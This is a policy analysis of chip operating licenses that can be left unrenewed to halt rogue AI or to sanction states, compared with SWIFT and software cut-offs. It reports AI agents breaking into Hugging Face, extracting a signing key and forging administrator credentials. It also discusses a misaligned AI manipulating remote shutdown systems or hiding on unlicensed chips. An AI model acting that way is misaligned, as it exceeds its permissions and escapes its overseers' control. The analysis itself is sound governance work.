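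A short power cut could make the refusal take effect much faster, because it would wipe out the remaining allowance in Petrie's security blocks. Once the issuer had stopped renewing, officials could turn a data center off for a minute and then back on, and the ordinary servers would restart but the AI chips would not. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, this would work only if the site had no unused licenses saved up.

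It may also take time to find out that an AI is responsible. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. According to RAND, they learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. In the real case in July, nine days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had done it.

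An issuer could shorten new licenses at the first serious alarm. If it switched from weekly to daily licenses, every chip would be on a daily license after a week, and refusing renewals would then stop them all within one day instead of seven. Owners could keep using their chips while investigators looked for the cause. The issuer would have to handle seven times as many renewals, and in the firmware design each renewal would use up a little of the chip's scarce write-once memory, but this seems manageable for a week or two.

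### A common training method that turns out to be dangerous

Non-renewal is best suited to Petrie's own example, in which a laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI is dangerous. In that case there may be no escaped AI to trace, and the danger is that other groups will use the same method in the following weeks or months.

Faster tools do not help much in a dangerous AI incident, because governments would first have to find every site with enough chips. Refusing to renew licenses would affect all the licensed chips, and a delay of a week or a month would often be acceptable. The delay would be a problem if a training run were almost finished, because its owner might hurry to complete it before the licenses expired.

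Explaining the refusal would be awkward. Owners and foreign governments would want to know why their chips were stopping, but a detailed answer could tell a malicious group which method to try. If several issuers had to refuse together, they would all need to see the laboratory's evidence. One of them might be a rival state, and that state might reasonably suspect that the reported danger was an excuse to slow it down.

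The stop might also have to last until researchers found a safer method or a way to detect the dangerous one, which could take many months. The issuer would then want to restart harmless work, beginning with owners who could show they only ran finished models. Barnett and colleagues outline a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments respond to an acute emergency and then monitor AI chips worldwide, either keeping them off or allowing work they can verify. Non-renewal could keep the chips off while governments set up the monitoring.

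Barnett and colleagues think governments may not consider a halt until there is an emergency. But the locks would take years to design and spread, so governments would have to install them before the emergency, when they might not yet be considering a halt.

### What else would stop

Hugging Face used AI both to discover the intrusion and to investigate it. One AI system sorted its security alerts, and others went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. It now advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

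That advice would be less useful during a worldwide refusal, because the defenders' chips would need licenses too. If licenses lasted a week, defenders would lose few chips during an investigation of a few hours, but all of them during a defense lasting weeks. If the attackers also used licensed chips, both sides would lose computing power at the same rate. But an AI hiding on unlicensed machines would keep running while law-abiding defenders lost the use of their chips.

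Vermeer says that using an electromagnetic pulse against an AI would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. By that standard, refusing to renew licenses worldwide makes sense against an AI that depends on licensed chips, but could be a serious mistake against one that doesn't. The license issuer might not know which kind of AI it was facing.

Armed forces would have similar worries. The Pentagon said in 2026 that the US military was fast becoming an "AI-first fighting force", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The military would be unlikely to let a regulator shut down its chips in a crisis by refusing to renew their licenses. Exempting military chips would solve that problem, but a mass refusal would then stop fewer chips, and other states would have a reason to demand exemptions for their own militaries.

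The harm to hospitals and banks is harder to estimate. It would depend on which of their systems used licensed chips and how well staff could manage without those systems. A hospital that used AI only to decide which scans to read first could go back to reading them in order of arrival. Patients would wait much longer at a hospital that had cut staff because AI read most of its scans. Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI, which would reduce the damage from any kind of shutdown.

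An issuer could not easily spare these services. Each license applies to a chip, and a hospital that buys an AI service over the internet may not know which chips it uses. The cloud company could move essential work onto a reserved group of chips and ask the issuer to keep renewing the licenses for those chips. This would need planning and practice, and the issuer would have to check that nobody had moved the dangerous AI onto them too.

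### How people or an AI could misuse the switch

Sastry and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that malicious people or a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could manipulate a remote disabling system to shut down computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or, in some situations, endangering lives. They conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and that it should be limited to particular cases, such as those where fast enforcement is especially valuable.

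An attacker would need a signing key to keep its own chips running. This threat is less hypothetical since the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents extracted a signing key from an internal server and used it to forge administrator credentials. An issuer should protect its keys much better than that, but it might be defending them against AI systems more capable than those of July 2026.

Stopping other people's chips could be easier, because an attacker would not need a key. Licensed chips stop by default, so the attacker would only have to keep the issuer offline until the licenses expired. If licenses lasted 12 hours, a 12-hour outage would stop every chip that had no spare license. The same outage would stop about 7% of chips on weekly licenses and less than 2% of chips on monthly ones. Longer licenses also give operators time to get renewals another way, such as over the satellite links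 that Petrie suggests.

An attacker could also trick the issuer into refusing to renew licenses. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in the attackers' logs, and similar decoys might lead an issuer to stop an innocent company's chips, or a whole country's. Waiting for better evidence would reduce that risk but give a real rogue AI more time to spread.

Very short licenses would let non-renewal stop a rogue AI's chips sooner, but they are risky because they would also make it easier for a rogue AI with good hacking skills to stop everyone else's. Keeping licenses at about a week in normal times and shortening them only after an alarm would limit this risk, although the chips would then be most vulnerable to an attack on the issuer during the emergency.

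## Would it work as a sanction, judging by cut-offs from payment networks and software?

Governments impose sanctions to change what another government does, or to deny it the means of doing it. Refusing to renew the operating licenses of one country's chips could do either. Keeping enough chips off for long enough would deny the country computing power, but changing its government's behavior would require hurting that government more than giving in would, and nobody has tried this with chips. The nearest precedents are the payment cut-offs that governments have used against Iran and Russia, and a few cases in which companies disabled software or machines that customers had paid for.

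### What makes a network usable for coercion

Political scientists call this kind of pressure weaponized interdependence, in which a state gains a bargaining advantage over others by using its position in a network they depend on (Drezner, 2020, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*). The theory comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which starts with how networks grow. A bank gains most by joining the payment network that most other banks already use, so the largest network keeps growing and most traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a state with authority over one can use it to watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

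The main example is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. According to *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023), 239 banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973. European banks had feared that a rival Citibank system would give an American company a monopoly. By 2020, SWIFT connected more than 11,000 institutions and carried an average of 37.7 million messages a day.

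Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both legal or physical control over a network's hub and domestic institutions that let it order a cut-off. The United States had most of the internet's hubs but no good legal means of making its companies cut other countries off, so it used the hubs for surveillance. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but struggled to act unless all its members agreed. Some markets have no hub, such as oil, which has too many sellers and buyers for any state to control the trade from one point.

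SWIFT has been unwilling to disconnect banks without a legal order. According to Cipriani and colleagues, human rights groups asked it from 2004 onward to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, but it refused, saying that no EU law required it to.

By these standards, an operating-license scheme would be an unusually strong chokepoint, because a chip's owner has nowhere else to get a renewal. The issuer's government would still need a law allowing it to order refusals for foreign policy reasons. If several countries could each issue the licenses, it would also need all the others to agree to refuse, much as the United States needed Europe's agreement with SWIFT.

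Licensed chips might not hold their users as long as SWIFT does. Banks stay with SWIFT because it is an efficient way to reach the other banks that use it. A chip license gives the owner no such benefit, and he can replace his chips with unlicensed ones one at a time, without waiting for anyone else to switch. Software written for Nvidia's chips does make switching harder, but it would do so even without the lock. Farrell and Newman think states stay in a network only as long as leaving would hurt them more than staying. For licensed chips, that depends mostly on how good the other chips are.

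### Iran's banks in 2012

In January 2012, the American campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran wrote to SWIFT, accusing it of helping Iran pay for a nuclear weapons program. On February 2, a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. The EU banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks in March, and SWIFT then disconnected as many as 30, including the central bank. According to Farrell and Newman, the cut-off came about seven weeks after the letter.

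Nobody can say how much the SWIFT ban alone hurt Iran. Its oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013 and its economy shrank, but the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Farrell and Newman give some diplomatic evidence that the ban mattered, writing that lifting it was a top priority for Iran's foreign minister in the nuclear talks, although the remark they quote from him is about sanctions in general.

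The talks produced an agreement in 2015 in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and SWIFT reconnected most of the banks early the next year. This is the best evidence that a payment cut-off can coerce a government. But a government that concedes may not keep its access for long. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and that November SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again under American pressure, although the EU opposed the suspension.

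Iranian networks have continued to move money through foreign banks. US Treasury investigators found that a branch of Egypt's Banque Misr in the United Arab Emirates had handled $1.8 billion in transactions for them, according to Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*.

### Russia's banks and reserves in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. On February 26–27, the United States and its allies announced that they would bar some Russian banks from SWIFT and impose sanctions on Russia's central bank. The SWIFT ban took effect on March 12 and covered seven banks at first. It left out Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European countries needed them to pay for Russian oil and gas. The EU added Sberbank in June. The US Treasury also exempted many energy payments from its sanctions until March 2025.

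The measures against the central bank were faster and larger. From February 28, they blocked its access to about $300 billion of its roughly $640 billion in reserves. A central bank uses reserves to buy its own currency when the price is falling, so the bank was less able to support the ruble when it most needed to. By March 11, the ruble's official exchange rate had fallen by about a third.

Most of the ruble's fall came before SWIFT disconnected anyone, which suggests that the reserve freeze and panic mattered more. This evidence is imperfect, because people had known about the SWIFT ban for two weeks and may have sold rubles before it took effect. Western companies were also leaving Russia, and governments were restricting exports to it.

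Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, limited transfers abroad, and helped require exporters to sell most of their foreign earnings for rubles. The ruble was back at its prewar level in April. Energy exports, which the exemptions had protected, still brought in foreign currency. The economy shrank by 1% to 2% in 2022 and grew again in 2023, and Russia continued the war.

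### What a payment cut-off does by itself

SWIFT carries messages but does not hold or move money, as Cipriani and colleagues stress. Banks settle international payments through correspondents, which are foreign banks where they keep accounts. A Russian bank cut off from SWIFT could still send instructions to a willing correspondent some other way, at greater cost and risk, but without correspondents it could not settle these payments even if it kept SWIFT. A ban on messaging alone should therefore do less harm than sanctions that scare away correspondents.

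Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, measured how sanctions affected correspondent banking relationships. The chance that a bank had a correspondent for dollar payments fell from 87% before sanctions to 28% afterwards. For euros it fell from 85% to 22%, and for pounds from 53% to 9%, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The figures include only banks that still reported at least one correspondent in some currency, so the true losses were probably greater. Banks that kept some access to dollars typically had to go through about a third more intermediaries to reach banks in their main trading partners.

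A chip whose license isn't renewed has no such longer route. But the result for the country as a whole could still resemble what happened with banks, because its developers could move work to chips that don't need licenses, or to chips in other countries, and pay more for less computing power.

The study also found that sanctions affected unsanctioned banks. In Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, foreign correspondents withdrew from these banks too, probably because they feared future sanctions or the cost of checking every customer. This made it harder for unsanctioned banks to take over the sanctioned banks' business. A refusal to renew licenses would not spread this way. Chips not covered by the refusal would run as before, and their owners could rent them to the sanctioned companies unless a separate rule stopped them.

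Many of the unsanctioned banks turned to the Chinese yuan. In 2021, the dollar or euro gave banks in Belarus the shortest payment route to over 80% of foreign institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025, the dollar and euro together accounted for less than half of the shortest routes and the yuan for about 20%, more than the dollar alone.

Russia had already begun to move its borrowing out of dollars after milder sanctions in 2014, which did not restrict any particular currency. By 2021, the dollar's share of foreign banks' claims on Russia had fallen from 65% to 25%, while the euro's had risen from 20% to 45% (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*, 2025). The shift protected Russia less than it might have, because the EU joined the sanctions in 2022.

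China and Russia have built alternatives to SWIFT. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, processed about 8.2 million payments worth 175 trillion yuan (some $24 trillion) in 2024. On an average day in 2020, SWIFT carried about twice as many payment messages as CIPS processed payments in all of 2024, although one payment can involve several messages. Russia's messaging system, SPFS, had about 400 members in 2018, nearly all Russian, and 23 foreign banks joined in 2020, according to Global Finance. By early 2025, it had roughly 180 foreign members in some two dozen countries.

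Alternative payment networks have helped countries under sanctions but have not replaced the main network for anyone else. The yuan's share of global payments is still only 2.88%, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, and the dollar makes up 58% of the world's currency reserves.

### How often do sanctions achieve their aim?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007), the standard count, covers about 200 episodes since the First World War. It judges that sanctions contributed to at least partial success in 34% of them. The rate was about 50% when the aim was a modest change of policy, such as the release of a prisoner, and around 30% when the aim was to weaken the target's military or force some other major change.

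Robert Pape thought even this was too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in.

South Africa shows why the judgments differ. Apartheid ended in 1994 after decades of sanctions, which could be counted a success, but Cipriani and colleagues cite an estimate that the sanctions of the 1980s cost the country less than 0.25% of its national product a year. Britain and Germany, the two largest investors, had not made them binding. Despite the modest record of sanctions, governments have come to use them more often. The same article reports 52 episodes beginning in the 1950s and 257 in the 2010s.

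Threatening sanctions seems to work better than imposing them. In an earlier article, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner looked at disputes over issues such as trade, labor and the environment. Many ended before the sender imposed sanctions, and those brought larger concessions than the disputes in which it did impose them. This makes sense because a target that would give in to sanctions does better to give in before they start, which leaves the more stubborn targets to be sanctioned. The finding may not carry over to disputes about national survival, which are harder to settle at any stage.

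Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) suggests that rivals are poor targets for sanctions. A government that expects more conflicts with the country imposing sanctions worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, so it will endure serious harm to avoid giving way. Allies expect fewer conflicts and concede more easily, but governments seldom want to punish their allies. An American refusal to renew licenses for Chinese chips would face the difficulty of sanctioning a rival, and the demand would probably be large, such as that China stop a military AI project.

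Operating licenses have a further weakness as a means of coercion. If the target gives in, the issuer signs new licenses, but those last only a week or a month, and the issuer could repeat the threat at every renewal. Iran's agreement with six powers restored its access to SWIFT for less than three years. A government that had to yield again each license term might well refuse to yield the first time.

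### Software and machines that companies switched off

In these four cases, the supplier or a dealer could disable something the customer was already using.

| Case | Who decided | How fast | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe, citing a US executive order | Two months after the order, with 21 days' notice | The US government gave Adobe permission to continue, on the last day of the notice |
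| Farm machines from Ukraine, 2022 | The dealer or the maker, Deere | Within weeks of the theft | No reported restart |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | The US government imposed the sanctions; accounts differ on who closed the mailbox | Within about three months | No reported restoration |
| Nayara Energy in India, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Four days after the EU's decision | Microsoft restored service eight days later |

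In October 2019, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, told users in Venezuela that it would deactivate all their accounts, citing an executive order. The order was directed at Venezuela's government and those who supported it, and Adobe read it far more broadly than it had to. Adobe also said at first that it could not give refunds.

Remotely locked farm machines are the closest match to a locked chip. In spring 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 tractors, harvesters and other machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some went to Chechnya, over 700 miles away, where the thieves found them locked remotely. A person close to the dealer said the thieves had hired consultants to get around the lock and could sell the machines for parts anyway.

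Those machines had to receive a command to shut down, which a careful thief might have blocked by removing the antenna. An operating license avoids that problem because the chip stops working unless the license is renewed. A thief would also have less to sell if each chip is useless without a signature, though memory and other components might still have some value.

Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, came under US sanctions in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but said it had never suspended services to the court. The loss of that one account was enough to lead the court to decide in October to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German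 product.

The Russian company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and on July 22 Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Neither Indian nor American law required this. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services on July 30.

The four cut-offs provide little evidence about coercion, because no government changed its policy in response. They do show that companies may go further than the law demands, and that whether a cut-off lasts can depend on whether its target has help from a friendly court or a powerful customer. A license issuer that followed fixed legal rules might avoid exceeding the law's demands. But a chip maker that controlled the licenses, or feared sanctions itself, could easily repeat Adobe's mistake with a country's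 entire stock of chips.

### How chip licenses compare

| | Payment networks | Software and machines | Mass non-renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property already paid for | Russia still owns its reserves but cannot use them | Subscriptions and machines stop working | Chips stop working |
| Delay | Almost none for reserves; two weeks from announcement for SWIFT in 2022 | Days to months | One license term, longer with spares |
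| Restart | After nearly four years for Iran | After eight days for Nayara | As soon as the issuer signs new licenses |
| Exemptions | By bank, mainly for energy | By customer | By chip, whatever it is used for |
| Substitutes | Longer payment routes, other currencies | Rival software, repairs | Unlicensed chips, chips rented abroad |
| Cost to the sanctioning side | Higher energy prices, less trust in the dollar | Lost customers | Lower chip sales, idle chips in friendly countries |

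Refusal is technically easy to reverse, but part of the damage is permanent from the first day. When a government unfreezes reserves, the owner gets the money back, whereas a chip that has been off for six months has permanently lost about a tenth of a five-year working life. It has lost more than a tenth of its value, because newer chips have made it less competitive in the meantime.

China's chips are worth less than the $300 billion in reserves that Russia lost access to. MIRI's draft treaty implies a price of roughly $31,000 for an H100. At that price, all of China's computing power at the end of 2025, about 2 million H100-equivalents, would have cost some $62 billion, about a fifth as much. Russia kept fighting without that money, so losing the chips' monetary value alone would be unlikely to change China's behavior. The work the chips do, however, may be worth much more to a government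 than their price.

Exemptions would also be harder to target. In 2022, the EU could spare energy payments by exempting two banks from the cut-off. A license issuer could not spare hospitals as precisely, because it would exempt chips rather than the work they do. Governments would also want exemptions for their own companies' data centers in the target country, and each exemption would leave computing power that somebody could rent.

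The sanctioning side would bear part of the cost before refusing any renewals, because buyers will consider the risk when they choose a chip. Suppose a buyer outside the United States thinks there is a 5% chance at the start of each year that the issuer will permanently refuse to renew. He can then expect an average of 4.3 years of use from a chip that would otherwise last five, or 14% less. He should want a discount of about that size relative to an equally good chip that needs no license. A buyer in a country with bad relations with the United States would want a much larger discount or buy elsewhere.

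Refusing renewals even once might make everyone think they are more likely to be cut off. After the 2022 cut-offs, IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school, argued that a single exclusion gives others a reason to build alternatives, and predicted "the end of SWIFT as we know it". So far that has proved too pessimistic. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of the shortest payment routes rose by only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2025, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

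Buyers could abandon licensed chips more easily than the dollar, because no network of other users ties them to the chips. Farrell and Newman write that the initial American decision to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from supply chains appears to have made Beijing reconsider depending on foreign chips at all, and China has pushed domestic chips much harder since. China could also retaliate, for instance by restricting rare earth exports. The United States would have to count both responses among the drawbacks of the sanction.

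### How much would the lost computing power hurt?

The best recent evidence comes from an American rule on renting chips. Chinese companies cannot legally import the most advanced Nvidia chips, but they had been using them in data centers abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict this use. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

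The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The rule adds up the chips at sites that operate as one. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

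Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get an export license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers some changes of use after delivery, so an owner who bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company may need permission. That brings the law closer to an operating license. But if an owner ignores the rule, the chips will keep running, and the government has to discover the violation and punish the owner.

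AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (November 12, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad because they expected tighter rules. This resembles stockpiling licenses, which owners of licensed chips would presumably do if relations worsened.

The rule has also hurt third parties. DayOne, a data-center company in Singapore, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters took to be the Chinese company ByteDance, as 황 (2026) reports in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. In October, DayOne had arranged about $3.7 billion in further financing to expand in Malaysia. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

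The fall was modest, presumably because the owners could look for other customers. Mass non-renewal would instead leave the chips idle. At $7.19 an hour each, the owners of 100,000 idle B300s would lose about $17 million a day. A rule restricting which customers owners can serve is slower and easier to evade than a refusal to renew licenses, but it takes computing power only from the intended target.

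The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model needs a fixed amount of computing and nothing else delays the company, losing a share f of its chips makes each model take 1/(1 − f) times as long, so a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad.

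The same formula gives a rough idea of what a refusal might do to a company that now releases a major model every six months:

| Share of computing power lost | Months between major models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 33% | 9 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 24 |

Smuggled chips made up an estimated third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If all of them had carried the lock, refusing to renew their licenses would have lengthened a six-month gap to nine months for a company with the average mix of chips.

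The formula could overstate the delay. A company that uses 40% of its chips to serve customers could lose that many and still train at full speed if it were willing to drop the customers. A government that cared about a particular project could also give it chips from less important ones. But the formula could also understate the delay, because a large training run needs many chips in one place, so losing the biggest cluster might do more harm than losing the same number of chips elsewhere.

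Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed sources, and the company might still keep some access through export licenses or small data centers. Chinese developers also face obstacles other than limited computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American companies' better defenses against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule could delay the model further, into 2027.

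Developers can also make up for some of the loss. In the same month, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters whose new design lets it match models about three to four times larger. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the leading American models with far fewer chips. However, Moonshot has been accused of improperly copying capabilities from those models and using export-controlled Nvidia hardware (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*).

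A delay of six months or a year could matter a lot in a close race, so a refusal might be worth using to slow a rival down. It is much less likely to make the rival's government give in. China has been under American chip controls since October 2022, and it has responded by renting, smuggling and building chips rather than abandoning the projects the controls were meant to prevent.

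## How could the targeted state respond?

A government that feared mass non-renewal could find other sources of computing power or refuse to buy any chip that a foreign issuer can stop. Once the issuer refused to renew the licenses, the government could respond more harshly by cutting off goods that the issuer's country needs, attacking the issuer, or using its last weeks of computing power on something it would not otherwise have risked.

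### Refusing chips with an off-switch

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export rules, and the US government had agreed only that month to let sales resume. The regulator required Nvidia to explain the risk and hand over supporting documents. Such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

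A few days later, Nvidia rejected any kind of off-switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such a switch a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that had a backdoor for the government and turned out to have serious flaws. It also compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

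The parking brake comparison fits an operating license. The Clipper Chip comparison fits less well, because that chip would have let the government read private messages, while a license gives the issuer no access to data. Nvidia also objects mainly to controls that work without the user's knowledge, and the buyer of a licensed chip would know about the lock. The objection about a single point of failure still applies, because anyone who stole the signing key or stopped the issuer from granting licenses could affect every chip that relied on that issuer.

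China has since restricted chips that have no known lock. The United States eased its export rules for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in January 2026, and Beijing then became the main obstacle to sales. In July, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The first deliveries followed in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside mainland China.

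By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). An H200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as an H100, so these chips would have added about 30% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Beijing was holding back more computing power than Huawei would make in a year at its late-2025 rate. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not say why or for how long (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

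Beijing says it worries about depending on American technology. Operating licenses would make that dependence much deeper, because a foreign government could then disable chips China already had as well as block sales of new ones. Beijing turned away H200s that didn't need an operating license, so it seems unlikely to welcome chips that do unless it has run out of alternatives.

### How close China is to doing without

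Chinese AI chips are selling as fast as factories can make them. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). By June, Huawei and other Chinese makers had overtaken Nvidia in China (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026).

Nvidia's absence explains much of that lead. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in October that the supply of the company's Ascend chips still fell far short of domestic demand, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Asking prices for one Ascend model had risen by 20% to 50% in two months. Liang (2026) adds in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200.

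The main bottleneck for Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a chip's processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

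China therefore cannot replace American chips soon, but it could make a refusal less damaging without matching American output. It could reserve its own chips for the armed forces and the most important AI projects, and leave foreign ones to companies that could survive losing them. Beijing already encourages companies to divide chips by task, using Chinese ones for inference and keeping the H200s for training. It would have to change that policy if the H200s came with a lock, because a refusal would then hit training hardest.

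### Would buyers accept a lock if they had no other choice?

Chinese companies want American chips badly enough that many would probably accept a lock on them. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules still allow.

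Suppose a company can choose between an unlocked server at that tripled price and a locked one at the old price. If the unlocked server lasts five years, each year of use costs 60% of the old price. If the company sees a 30% chance at the start of each year that the issuer will permanently refuse to renew, it can expect about 1.9 years of use from the locked server, each costing about 52% of the old price. Even with this very high risk of refusal, the locked server is slightly cheaper per year of use.

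Buyers outside China may have no alternative to licensed American chips. Huxiu reports that Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad while it cannot meet demand at home. A company in Southeast Asia that refused the American chips would therefore have trouble finding enough others.

But the buyer's government may see the risk differently. A company cares about the expected cost of its own servers, whereas a government has to consider losing all the country's locked chips in the same month, probably during a confrontation. China's government decides which chips can be imported, and it has reportedly made some approvals depend on purchases of Chinese chips in a ratio of 70 to 30 (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

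Tang and Tran think H200 imports may temporarily give China computing power while its own chip industry grows. They also warn that each new condition on American chips may shorten the period in which the United States has any leverage. A license lock would be an especially strict condition. China might accept locked chips while it had few of its own and stop buying them once it could do without them, so the issuer's power to hurt China would be greatest in the first few years.

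The targeted state might find a jointly designed lock easier to accept. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every chip, which would lock if the two processors gave different results, or could put one tamper-proof enclosure inside another. International inspectors could also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand and someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of the altered ones.

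These measures protect a buyer against hidden off switches, but not against an issuer that openly refuses to renew a license. Before accepting such licenses, a wary state would want its own signing key and a rule that its signature alone is enough to keep its chips running. Nobody could then use the scheme to sanction that state.

### Retaliation with rare earths

In 2025, China showed that it could respond to chip controls by withholding rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

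| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Raises tariffs; requires export licenses for the H20 | Requires export licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| May | Restricts sales of chip-design software | Approves rare-earth exports slowly |
| June–July | Lifts the software restrictions; agrees to H20 sales | Speeds up approvals |
| September–October | Extends its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms; threatens an extra 100% tariff | Adds five more rare earths; claims control over foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese ones |
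| October 30 | Agrees to suspend the ownership rule for a year | Agrees to suspend the October controls for a year |

In May, the month after China introduced its licensing system, it exported 74% fewer rare-earth magnets than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for about a week because it could not get enough of them. The two presidents agreed on the October truce in South Korea. China kept the licensing system, so it could slow exports again whenever it chose.

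The United States lifted or suspended chip-related restrictions after China tightened rare earth supplies, which is fairly good evidence that retaliation can change US policy. Rare earths were not the only reason, though. Nvidia had also lobbied for months to sell to China, and both governments wanted relief from tariffs.

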